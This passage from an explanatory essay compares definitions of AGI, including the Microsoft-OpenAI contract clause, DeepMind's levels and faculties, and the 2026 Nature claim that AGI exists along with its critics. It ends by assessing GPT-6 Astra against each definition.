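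This threshold does not compare the system with people. A narrow program could meet it by designing a few very profitable drugs, while a system that could do every human job might miss it if rivals sold similar systems and drove the price down. The profit test is easier to check than the charter's definition, but it reportedly concerned the *ability* to generate the profits, so somebody would still have had to forecast them.

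OpenAI (2025) announced new terms on October 28, 2025, as part of its conversion into a public benefit corporation. An independent expert panel would now verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI kept the first move, because the panel had nothing to verify until OpenAI declared something. OpenAI (2026) then announced a simpler agreement on April 27, 2026:

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
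| Deciding that AGI exists | OpenAI declares it, and the panel verifies it | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, including models after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" |

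The October announcement named no panel members and gave no definition for them to apply. In a joint statement in February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said the contractual definition of AGI had not changed, but still did not publish it. So outsiders could not tell whether the panel would have judged AGI by profits, work or something else.

The April announcement never mentions AGI. Willison inferred from the words "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" that the clause was no longer in effect, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported that it had ended. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) added that the panel had ended too. These conclusions are well supported for the payments and exclusivity, which no longer depend on AGI. They are less certain for the research methods, because the companies did not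 say what happened to that provision.

*Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported another revision in July, but Microsoft had already lost its exclusive rights in April, so this may be the same deal. As of late 2026, the clause appears to be no longer in effect, and OpenAI can call a system AGI without changing what it owes Microsoft.

A court nearly had to consider whether OpenAI's models, including GPT-4, were approaching AGI, because Elon Musk, who cofounded the company and later sued it, wanted a legal ruling on it. Observer's *The Real Stakes Behind Elon Musk's Showdown with Sam Altman* (2026) connects this request to the Microsoft agreements, which excluded AGI. The jury rejected the lawsuit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

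### DeepMind's levels

The DeepMind team, which included Shane Legg, avoided a single threshold for AGI. Morris and colleagues rated systems on two axes. Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle, and is either narrow or general. A general system handles a wide range of nonphysical tasks, including learning new skills. Performance is how well the system does those tasks, and has six levels:

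| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | | Calculator software | Crowdsourced human work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | DALL-E 2 (an image generator) | None |
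| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold (which predicts the shapes of proteins) | None |

A 2025 revision renamed the fourth level "Exceptional".

Morris and colleagues rated the best language models of 2023 as Emerging AGI. The models were already Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple programs, but weaker at most others, including mathematics. This rating is close to Bubeck and colleagues' verdict that GPT-4 was an early and incomplete AGI, but it sounds less dramatic because an Emerging system need only match an unskilled person. Morris and colleagues thought Competent AGI best fitted what most people had previously meant by AGI. The ratings are now mainly of historical interest, since language models have become strong at mathematics, for instance.

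The DeepMind team used levels partly because they make it easier to discuss what happens on the way to AGI. The researchers expected Expert AGI to displace many workers, and thought the most extreme risks would probably come with the two levels above it. They rated autonomy separately, on a scale from no AI through AI as a tool to AI as an independent agent, whereas OpenAI's charter includes autonomy in its definition of AGI. Under DeepMind's scheme, a system could be a Virtuoso AGI even if its owners never let it act alone, just as people might still use ordinary cars for driving tests after self-driving cars become common.

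### Percentiles of whom

Morris and colleagues define their percentiles relative to adults who have the relevant skill, so they would compare a system's English writing only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

The choice of comparison group makes a large difference to a system's level. Suppose one adult in ten can program, and a system programs better than half of them. It is at the 50th percentile of programmers, which makes it Competent. Among all adults it is at the 95th, which would make it Expert, because it also beats the nine in ten who can't program. The comparison with programmers is more useful to anyone thinking of hiring a programmer, but somebody still has to decide who counts as one. If the group includes everyone who once took a beginners' course, the median drops and the system could go up a level.

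The comparison also depends on which tools the people are allowed to use. Morris and colleagues note that measuring a self-driving car against a driver with no modern safety aids would be a poor test of whether the car is safe enough, since real drivers have those aids. They let the choice of tools depend on the task.

Users may also get less out of a system than its level implies. The researchers rated DALL-E 2 Expert because it drew better pictures than most people can, though it had trouble with the number of fingers on a hand. They thought it might be only Competent in practice, because most users couldn't write prompts that brought out its best work, and some people were even selling prompts.

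### How many tasks a general system must pass

Morris and colleagues set numerical thresholds for performance but not for generality. They declined to say how many tasks a system must pass at a given level, or which ones. They expected the required share to be very high but probably below 100 percent, because individual people are generally intelligent even though they are also inconsistent.

They also wrote that a tester can show that a system falls short of a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. The two statements are hard to reconcile, because if any such task is enough, the pass mark is 100 percent after all. If a few failures are acceptable, the tester has to show that the failures are numerous or important enough to matter. The team called the share of tasks a system must pass an open research question and did not propose a benchmark, so the levels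 work more as a vocabulary for describing systems than as a test.

In 2026, Morris, Altman and colleagues gave a firmer answer by treating a system's level of AGI as a floor, the level it reaches in all its abilities even if some are much higher. This floor is stricter than any of the averages of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains. The result of Fourati's formula approaches it as p approaches negative infinity.

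DeepMind's minimum standard and OpenAI's majority standard can rank the same two systems in opposite orders. Suppose there are ten kinds of computer work of equal economic value. System A is at the 95th percentile of skilled workers in eight of them and at the 20th in the other two, while System B is at the 55th percentile in all ten. B meets DeepMind's minimum for the Competent level, and A does not. If only computer work counts, A ranks higher under OpenAI's charter definition because it clearly outperforms people at most of that work, while B is only slightly better than the typical worker at each kind.

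A would probably change the economy sooner. Morris, Altman and colleagues similarly write that a system could replace workers in some industries before it reached Expert AGI, if it had the right strengths and its weakest abilities were good enough. They also hypothesize that very uneven systems will tend to work alongside people, who can do what the systems do badly, and that more even systems could replace people entirely once they became cheap enough.

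### Measuring an uneven profile

To measure unevenness, Morris, Altman and colleagues subtract the average human score on a task from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation of the human scores. They cap the result at 3 in either direction, so that one extreme strength can't dominate. The "jaggedness index" is the standard deviation of these results across tasks. They illustrate it with two Gemini models on a mathematics contest and on ARC-AGI-1:

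| | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both tasks and less uneven, because its visual reasoning improved more than its mathematics.

The researchers call the example simplified, and two tasks are far too few to describe a model. The columns also use different comparison groups. The researchers compare the mathematics scores with what they call an expert average, taken from the AIME, a contest that only strong high-school mathematicians qualify to take. They compare the ARC-AGI-1 scores with an ordinary human average. A typical adult would solve almost none of the AIME problems, so against typical adults both models would probably reach the cap of 3 in mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro's index would then be about 2.0 instead of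 1.5, and Gemini 3 Pro's would be about 1.3 instead of 0.9. The newer model would still be smoother, but both would look considerably more uneven.

### The choice to leave out physical tasks

In 2023, Morris and colleagues left physical tasks out of their definition of AGI because robots lagged well behind software and most other definitions also concentrated on cognitive tasks. They accepted that a system might need a body to learn some things about the world, but they considered this a route to AGI, not part of its definition. In their view, physical ability makes a system more general but is not required for AGI.

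Excluding physical tasks fits how people talk about one another, since someone who is paralyzed can be generally intelligent. It fits the economic question less well, because the work of a nurse or an electrician requires both judgment and manual skill, and a system with only the judgment could not do the job. The same choice moved the invented system from 40 percent to 80. A company can reasonably include or exclude physical tasks, but readers need to know which it did before they draw conclusions about jobs.

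### DeepMind's 2026 plan for testing

In March 2026 another DeepMind team, again including Legg, published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), which divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. For each faculty, testers would give a system and people the same wide range of private tasks under the same conditions, then report the percentage of people the system beats.

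AI systems would be compared with a representative sample of adults who have at least the equivalent of a high-school education. Burnell and colleagues wanted to cover the full range of human ability, but thought that real-world work relies on abilities that mature in adulthood and usually depend on schooling. The 2023 definition used skilled adults instead, which is a different comparison because a system could know more medicine than the median high-school graduate and still know less than every doctor.

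One of their milestones is a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties, which they describe as matching the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. That is true of each faculty separately but not of all ten together, because most people are above the median on at least one. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, only about 9 percent of people are below the median on all ten, so a system just above every median would match only those people on every faculty. Only about 9 percent of people would also meet the milestone themselves, so it is much harder to reach than "typical adult" suggests.

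The new framework is also less clear about physical ability than the levels are. It lists motor control, including control of robots, under generation but doesn't say whether an AGI must have it. Burnell and colleagues say they care only about what a system accomplishes, not how, but they add that automatic pattern matching would not normally count as reasoning, a rule that a tester can't apply by seeing only correct answers.

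The paper profiles only hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public hackathon to help fill them. Even a complete set of tests would not answer OpenAI's question. Burnell and colleagues expect weak planning to hurt a system on long projects, for example, but say that researchers still have to show how each faculty affects performance in real work. Until then, the team wants anyone deploying a system to test it on the job it will do.

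## The 2026 argument in Nature that AGI already exists

In February 2026, a month before DeepMind published its plan for testing, four academics argued in *Nature* that AGI already existed. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the best large language models are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards". Bubeck and colleagues had called GPT-4 an early and incomplete AGI in 2023, but the new article used neither qualification.

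Eddy Keming Chen is a philosopher, Mikhail Belkin works on machine learning, Leon Bergen is a linguist and computer scientist, and David Danks works on data science and philosophy. Their argument has five steps:

1. People have general intelligence.
2. It therefore can't require anything that no person can do, or anything that someone could lack and still be intelligent.
3. People judge one another's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
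4. The best language models perform at least as well as people across a wide range of subjects.
5. By the standard people apply to one another, the models have general intelligence too.

Some philosophers found this convincing or even overdue, but critics have attacked every step.

### What general intelligence doesn't require

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They describe it as sufficient breadth (ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work) and depth (doing well in them). They set no threshold because they think any exact one would be arbitrary, and rely instead on clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

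This definition mostly lists subjects, rather than the mental abilities listed in the 1994 definition. It also doesn't require learning quickly, so a system could meet it and still fall short on one of those seven abilities.

Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, lists four things that Chen and colleagues exclude from the requirements:

- Perfection, because even experts make mistakes in their own fields.
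- Mastery of everything, because no individual can do every cognitive task.
- Similarity to the human mind, because the brain is only one possible design.
- Superintelligence, because a system can match people without surpassing them.

These exclusions are reasonable, and they count against some popular standards for AGI. The assumption that people have general intelligence is more open to dispute. Alison Gopnik denies it, and the psychologist Steven Pinker has called the concept of general intelligence meaningless, although he exempts the statistical factor *g*. Chen and colleagues set such views aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI. They also think that Alan Turing, whose 1950 paper proposed the imitation game now called the Turing test, would have shared their assumption. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran doubted this in a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*,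 a Daily Nous post that quotes parts of the article. He noted that Turing's paper asks whether machines can think and hardly uses the word "intelligence" after the title.

Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, objects that the definition is circular, since "cognitive" tasks are usually just the ones that take intelligence. The clear cases partly resolve this problem, because people can learn what a word means from examples. But examples don't show which features of a person matter, which is what the two sides disagree about.

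### Three tiers of evidence

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into tiers of increasing difficulty, and say that the best models have reached the first two:

| Tier | What it takes | Reached? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Gold-medal olympiad results, PhD-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
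| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not claimed, and not required, since few people manage it |

The evidence for the first tier includes a 2025 experiment by Jones and Bergen (not Leon Bergen). *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) describes its design. In each five-minute round, an interrogator chatted on a split screen with a person and an AI system, then said which was the person. The 284 participants each completed eight rounds. Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time.

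If the interrogators had been unable to tell GPT-4.5 from the people, they would have picked it as the human about 50 percent of the time. They picked it 73 percent of the time, which means that they noticed some difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it. GPT-4.5 apparently matched their idea of a person better than the people did. This is impressive mimicry, but the result reflects the interrogators' expectations as much as the model's intelligence.

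The format matters too. In a game described in *Who are you?* (2026), more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with a single partner, either a person or one of several language models. They recognized the models 60 percent of the time. Setting and culture may also matter. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model passed a Turing test in Finland but cautions that it might not pass in other social settings.

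The expert tier is much better evidence, because sounding human doesn't help a model prove a theorem. Mindplex's *Turing's Ghost in the Machine* (2026) lists olympiad medals, new theorems and PhD-level physics problems among the Nature article's examples. Most of these involve problems with definite answers. Practical reasoning is harder to score, so the claim that models have reached expert level there relies more on judgment.

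### Replies to five objections

Chen and colleagues answer ten objections in a short article. Five of them bear most directly on whether models have general intelligence.

One objection is that models are "stochastic parrots" that only recombine patterns from their training data. Chen and colleagues reply that models solve new, unpublished mathematical problems. This is a good answer to the claim that models must fail at everything new. Some philosophers and scientists commenting on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) tried to defend the objection by saying that models can fill gaps between known examples but can't go beyond them. Another commenter answered that this distinction explains little, because texts can differ in so many ways that almost any new input lies outside the known examples.

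Some evidence still suggests that models can rely too heavily on familiar patterns. Melanie Mitchell's *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, describes a problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of them are a bit small. The total is 190, and the size of the five is irrelevant. Researchers at Apple found that adding details like this made several models do much worse. The models in that study are now old, and the result doesn't rule out that models can solve new problems, but it shows why a model that solves a few hard problems may still fail easy ones.

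A second objection is that models have no body. Chen and colleagues reply that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to them by radio, and that physical disability did not reduce Stephen Hawking's intelligence. They consider the demand for a body anthropocentric. Daniel Story pointed out on Daily Nous that Chen and colleagues' own starting definition is anthropocentric, since it refers to the tasks a human can do. Will Conner added that Hawking did have a body, and that the serious version of the objection is about adapting to feedback from one's surroundings. Hawking's case shows that someone can keep general intelligence after losing most movement, but not that anyone could acquire it without a body. That is a question about how intelligence develops, though, and researchers can test what a finished model can do regardless of how it was developed.

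Critics also say that models lack agency, because they generally act only when a user gives them a task. Chen and colleagues compare them to an Oracle of Delphi that answers accurately but only when asked. Even a sympathetic blog essay, *By reasonable standards… we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent*, calls this probably the strongest remaining objection. A commenter on Leiter Reports argued that nobody specifies the task in an open-ended situation, so a generally intelligent system has to work out what is worth doing. Another replied that models already set themselves subgoals, and that companies have safety reasons for not letting them choose their ultimate goals.

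Chen and colleagues are right that taking goals from someone else doesn't make a system unintelligent, since employees do it every day. But an employee who needed instructions for every step would seem less capable, so the ability to choose subgoals matters. Testers can measure this ability, and models have improved at it. A system without much autonomy could therefore meet Chen and colleagues' standard for AGI, but not the one in OpenAI's charter.

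The reply about slow learning is weaker. Children learn concepts from a few examples, whereas models need huge amounts of data. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to learn plays just as well as one who took a single year. That is true of chess, but the slower learner would probably also take longer to learn the next unfamiliar game, and coping with unfamiliar tasks is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence. Chollet holds that intelligence consists of efficient learning, so he would reject the reply entirely.

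The last of the five is about hallucinations. Chen and colleagues say that these are becoming rarer and that people also have false memories, often stated with confidence. A commenter on Daily Nous replied that a philosophy professor can usually say where her answers are likely to be shaky. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, describe a study in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources and often reached the same verdicts. When the evidence was thin or mixed, people often withheld judgment, while the models tended to answer confidently. A system can make errors and still be generally intelligent, but poor awareness of its own errors is a more serious weakness, because people can't tell which of its answers to check.

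Chen and colleagues defend each exclusion with a different example. Hawking could barely move, but he had goals and learned quickly. The slow chess master had a body and goals. The Oracle had no goals of its own, but it is imaginary. Each example may show that one feature is dispensable when the others are present, but none shows that a system could have general intelligence while lacking all of them, which is closer to a language model's situation.

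### Whether behavior is enough

Chen and colleagues treat general intelligence as the best explanation of what models do, just as people treat it as the best explanation of what other people do. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter that *Nature* published in April, Vannacci (2026) rejects this comparison. He argues that nobody fully understands how human minds work, so there is no rival explanation for human behavior. But engineers built language models and know that they work by statistically optimized prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word). He thinks this mechanism explains the models' behavior without any need for intelligence. In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, Vannacci grants that a particular answer may be hard to trace, but says this makes models complex rather than mysterious.

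If neuroscientists one day explained all human behavior in terms of brain cells, Vannacci's argument would imply that people had no intelligence. It is more natural to say that the neuroscientists would have explained how human intelligence works. "Predicting the next token" also describes what a model was trained to do, but explains little about how the trained network does it. Leon Bergen told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". Researchers are starting to find out, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how they can now combine tests of behavior with evidence about what a model represents internally and how it uses those representations.

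The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better case on Daily Nous for treating people and models differently. He argues that an inference should use all the available evidence, including where the behavior came from. A quick look is enough to recognize fruit in a grocery store, but not if you know someone has been making convincing fakes. Likewise, humanlike conversation is weaker evidence of intelligence when it comes from a system trained on human text.

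Maudlin also cites the enormous lookup table. The example shows that intelligence is not the same as giving good answers, unless one agrees with Legg and Hutter that such a table would count as intelligent. It doesn't show that good answers are poor evidence of intelligence, because nobody could build such a table. Maudlin adds that language models prove an unintelligent system of practical size can give good answers, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

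Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, rejects functionalism, the view that whatever consistently behaves as if it were intelligent is intelligent. He considers it circular to build a system to produce signs of thought and then judge it by those signs. This is a strong objection to the Turing test result but a weaker one to the expert tier, because a correct program works regardless of what produced it. Salvaggio himself accepts that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can.

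Feser goes further and denies that evidence is relevant at all. He compares computers to stage magicians, whose tricks use ordinary methods and so are not real magic, even when perfect. He argues that computers process symbols by their physical properties, not their meaning, so they can only simulate intelligence. But brain cells also respond to physical and chemical signals. The argument works only if human thought involves something that no such process could produce, and someone who doubts that has no reason to accept the comparison.

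A commenter on Leiter Reports asked whether the intelligence belongs to GPT-5 as a whole or to a single conversation with it, and thought that companies had drawn these boundaries for marketing purposes. The choice can matter, since the same model scored very differently on ARC-AGI-3 with different harnesses. Specifying the model, its tools and what it can remember would remove most of the ambiguity.

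### Whether the authors changed the definition

Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who also published a short reply in *Nature*, deny that success on tests shows the breadth the argument requires. They say that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in new situations, and that Chen and colleagues weakened the definition to good performance on benchmarks. GPT-5 had been far from AGI a few months earlier by Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which Gary Marcus had also signed.

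The historical part of Quattrociocchi and colleagues' case is doubtful. They criticize definitions based on behavior, but they cite Legg and Hutter's definition, which judges an agent entirely by its results, as an example of the original standard. They also describe the meaning of AGI as broadly stable for many years, but Pennachin and Goertzel let the contributors to their 2007 book use different definitions.

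Their doubts about benchmarks are better founded. A model trained on similar questions may do badly in real settings that differ only slightly from the test. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) similarly argues that better scores don't show that models meet all the requirements of general intelligence, because existing benchmarks don't test for all of them. Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare models to pigeons that Richard Herrnstein, later a coauthor of *The Bell Curve*, helped train in the 1960s to pick out photographs with people in them. The pigeons succeeded even with new photographs, but this did not show that they could reason flexibly. The comparison is a fair warning against relying on any single test, though it is less effective against an argument based on success in many different subjects.

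Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. Chen and colleagues treat profitability as separate from intelligence, and they are right that a system could be capable even if slow adoption kept its economic effect small. Some of the other evidence from Quattrociocchi and colleagues is already out of date. They wrote that models struggled with long tasks and that the models' proofs of open problems mostly recombined known techniques. Since then, AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and the best models have become much better at long tasks.

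### Strange intelligence

Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, finished *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* two days after the *Nature* article appeared. Their argument challenges the idea that there is a human level for AI to reach, though they weren't replying to the article.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. Because there are many kinds of goal and environment, a system can be strong in some and weak in others. To place it on a single scale, someone would have to divide all tasks into types, weight each type and combine the results. One scheme might give a system a score of 3.56, and an equally plausible scheme might give a very different number. They therefore see general intelligence as a matter of degree along many dimensions,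 not as something a system either has or lacks.

They describe an intelligence as more "familiar" or more "strange" depending on how closely its workings and behavior resemble ours. AI is the strangest they know of, because it combines abilities far beyond ours with mistakes that few people would make, such as an image classifier confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle. They compare these errors to optical illusions, which fool nearly everyone but don't lead anyone to conclude that people lack intelligence. So a single result, whether an absurd failure or a high IQ score, can't settle whether a system has general intelligence.

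Chen and colleagues would agree with much of this. They also describe AI as an "alien" intelligence and don't expect it to fail in human ways. The disagreement is over their verdict, because if there is no single scale, "human-level" has no definite meaning for a system that is ahead of people in some respects and behind in others. *Turing cycles* (2026), a short reply on the philosopher P. D. Magnus's blog, reaches a similar conclusion. It calls human-level intelligence a tangle of abilities and answers the article's title question with both yes and no.

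The case against a single scale is weaker for people than for AI. The correlations behind *g* are strong enough for a single number to summarize part of the differences among people, although Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that different intellectual skills correlate poorly in humans. The case is also weaker when one system is better than another at everything, because every way of weighting the tasks gives the same ranking. If models caught up with people in every area where they are still behind, even someone who rejects a single scale could agree that the models had reached human level.

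Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, question the use of individual people as the standard, arguing that human intelligence is mainly social and collective, so matching one person would not mean matching humanity. Chen and colleagues could accept this, because they claim only that models have the kind of general intelligence an individual has. That standard is much lower than the combined ability of a laboratory or a profession, so a system can meet it without being able to replace either.

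## GPT-6 Astra judged by several definitions

Seven months after the *Nature* article, two leaders of the AI industry also said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote online that "AGI has arrived". Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, notes that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips.

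### The claims and the replies

Brockman was more cautious than Huang. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes him as saying that it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun, and that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this model. AGI Society quotes a firmer remark, "For me personally, I do think we're there." According to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, Brockman shared Huang's post but left readers to decide whether the AGI era began with Astra, its predecessor or its successor. Someone applying a definite test could have said which of the three models passed it first. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials.

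AGI Society pointed out that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold. Both had described AGI before, though. Brockman said earlier in 2026 that OpenAI was "70 to 80%" of the way there, R&D World reported. He expected an AGI that was still uneven but could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. If that test is a fair sample, Astra still fails at more than a quarter of such tasks, so it doesn't clearly meet Brockman's earlier description.

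Huang's definition of AGI has changed more. HotNews' *„Inteligența artificială generală a sosit”* (2026) reports that in 2023 he described AGI as software that could pass tests of normal human intelligence reasonably well, and expected it within five years. In the spring of 2026 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed. R&D World reports that he had in mind an AI agent that makes a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building another Nvidia at zero.

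Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", and called the post an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". On launch day, however, Marcus (2026) had called Astra itself an apparently genuine advance in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He was pleased that it built symbolic models of the games it played, an approach he had long argued for. He thought the main unknown was how robust this ability would be outside the games.

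Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that Astra failed at and an eight-year-old could do. He is probably right, but such a failure would count against Astra being AGI only if AGI has to match people at everything. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney doubted that Astra was AGI because AGI had no stable definition to judge it by. Her reason supports withholding a verdict, since without a definition nobody can say that Astra falls short either.

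OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI "a very poorly defined" term and an "irrelevant marketing term". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* reported that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 still ranked slightly above Astra on one index that combines many benchmarks. Anyone who calls Astra AGI because of its general performance should probably call Fable 5.1 AGI too.

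### Ten tasks from a bet

Marcus measured Astra against ten tasks from a bet he had made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In Marcus and Brundage, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they agreed that AI systems that could do eight of the ten would be strong evidence that the "general" in AGI had been achieved. A panel of judges will decide. The ten tasks need not all fall to one system, but ten completely separate systems would not count. They sorted the tasks by the level of human ability required:

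- Four are tasks for ordinary adults: following a new film, following a new novel, writing accurate short biographies and obituaries, and learning almost any new video game within hours.
- Two are tasks for experts: writing persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
- Four are at the limit of what people can do: writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays, making Nobel-caliber discoveries, and turning mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

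The first two groups contain six tasks, so a system needs at least two from the last group to reach eight. A system that matched ordinary adults and experts but not the very best people would fail, and few people, if any, could pass.

On launch day Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet done any of the ten tasks. A few days later, Business Today reported that he said Astra met one or two. The most likely candidates are the video games and the proofs. Astra had mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games and had just put a long new proof into checkable form, though the bet requires success on all 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

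Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of shifting the debate. Marcus had helped write *A Definition of AGI*, which uses a well-educated adult as its standard, but he answered Huang with tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence. The timing partly supports Marcus, because the bet came ten months before the definition. But the bet is also limited in a way Forrester's objection doesn't mention, because Marcus and Brundage agreed that passing would be strong evidence of generality and did not say that AGI requires passing. A score of one or two out of ten therefore shows that Astra has not met this test, but doesn't show that it isn't AGI.

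### The verdicts side by side

AGI Society, which grew out of the research community around Ben Goertzel, compared Astra with a long list of proposed tests and found that none was generally accepted. The list includes Turing's imitation game and tests in which a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen or earn a university degree. AGI Society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models for both the imitation game and the Lovelace test, which a machine passes by creating something its designers can't explain by its design.

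The table below shows whether GPT-6 Astra meets the definitions of intelligence and AGI discussed so far. An asterisk marks a verdict inferred from the evidence rather than given by whoever proposed the definition.

| Definition | What it requires | Evidence on Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 definition | Seven abilities, with no threshold | Strong at reasoning, planning and learning new games | Mostly met*; lasting learning from experience untested |
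| Legg and Hutter | Success at goals across all computable environments | No exact score is possible, and nobody knows a human's score | Untested |
| Gignac and Szodorai | Correlated scores across many AI systems | One system has no correlations | Does not apply |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Full marks in ten domains of human ability | No published score for all ten | Untested; probably not met* |
| ARC Prize | Learning any skill a human can, as efficiently | Near-perfect on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness | Untested beyond the games |
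| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Mixed scores on office tasks | Untested |
| DeepMind's Competent level | At least the median of skilled adults, on a wide range of nonphysical tasks | No agreed set of tasks | Untested |
| DeepMind's 2026 milestone | Above the adult median on ten faculties | Good tests are missing for several faculties | Untested |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | An open-ended range of tasks, even if done imperfectly | Much stronger than the 2023 models they accepted | Met* |
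| Chen and colleagues | Breadth and depth, with no exact threshold | Stronger than the models they judged | Met* |
| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten tasks | One or two, by Marcus's count | Not met |

"Untested" is the most common verdict, given for six of the eleven definitions. Some of the six have no workable test, while others could be tested, but nobody has done so or published the results. *A Definition of AGI* is the clearest example of the second group. Astra would probably fail its tests of memory between sessions.

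OpenAI also had a partial test of its charter's definition in GDPval, its own benchmark of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* points out that the company published many results for Astra but none on GDPval. A high score would have been closer to the charter's definition than anything OpenAI did publish, though it would not have proved AGI, because GDPval uses single tasks and jobs last for months. Astra scored 59.3 percent on a set of realistic office tasks called Agents' Last Exam and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which tests longer workflows. Without human workers' scores on the same tasks, these figures can't show whether Astra outperforms human workers.

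Astra meets only definitions that have no exact threshold. These are easier to apply favorably, though that doesn't make them wrong, since most ordinary concepts have no exact threshold either. In Musser (2026), *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas dates AGI to the first large language models because he considers generality separate from level of ability. He argues that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while an early language model was general but not very good. On this view, Astra is much more capable than the models of 2023 but no more deserving of the word "general".

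### Choices that change the verdict

Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it did nothing he couldn't do himself, though it worked faster. He meant this as a limitation, and he also thought it lacked a creative spark. But Goertzel is a mathematician by training and a pioneer of AGI research, and a system that could do whatever he can do at a computer would be far ahead of a typical adult. So his observation can count for or against Astra, depending on whether it is compared with typical adults or with experts like him.

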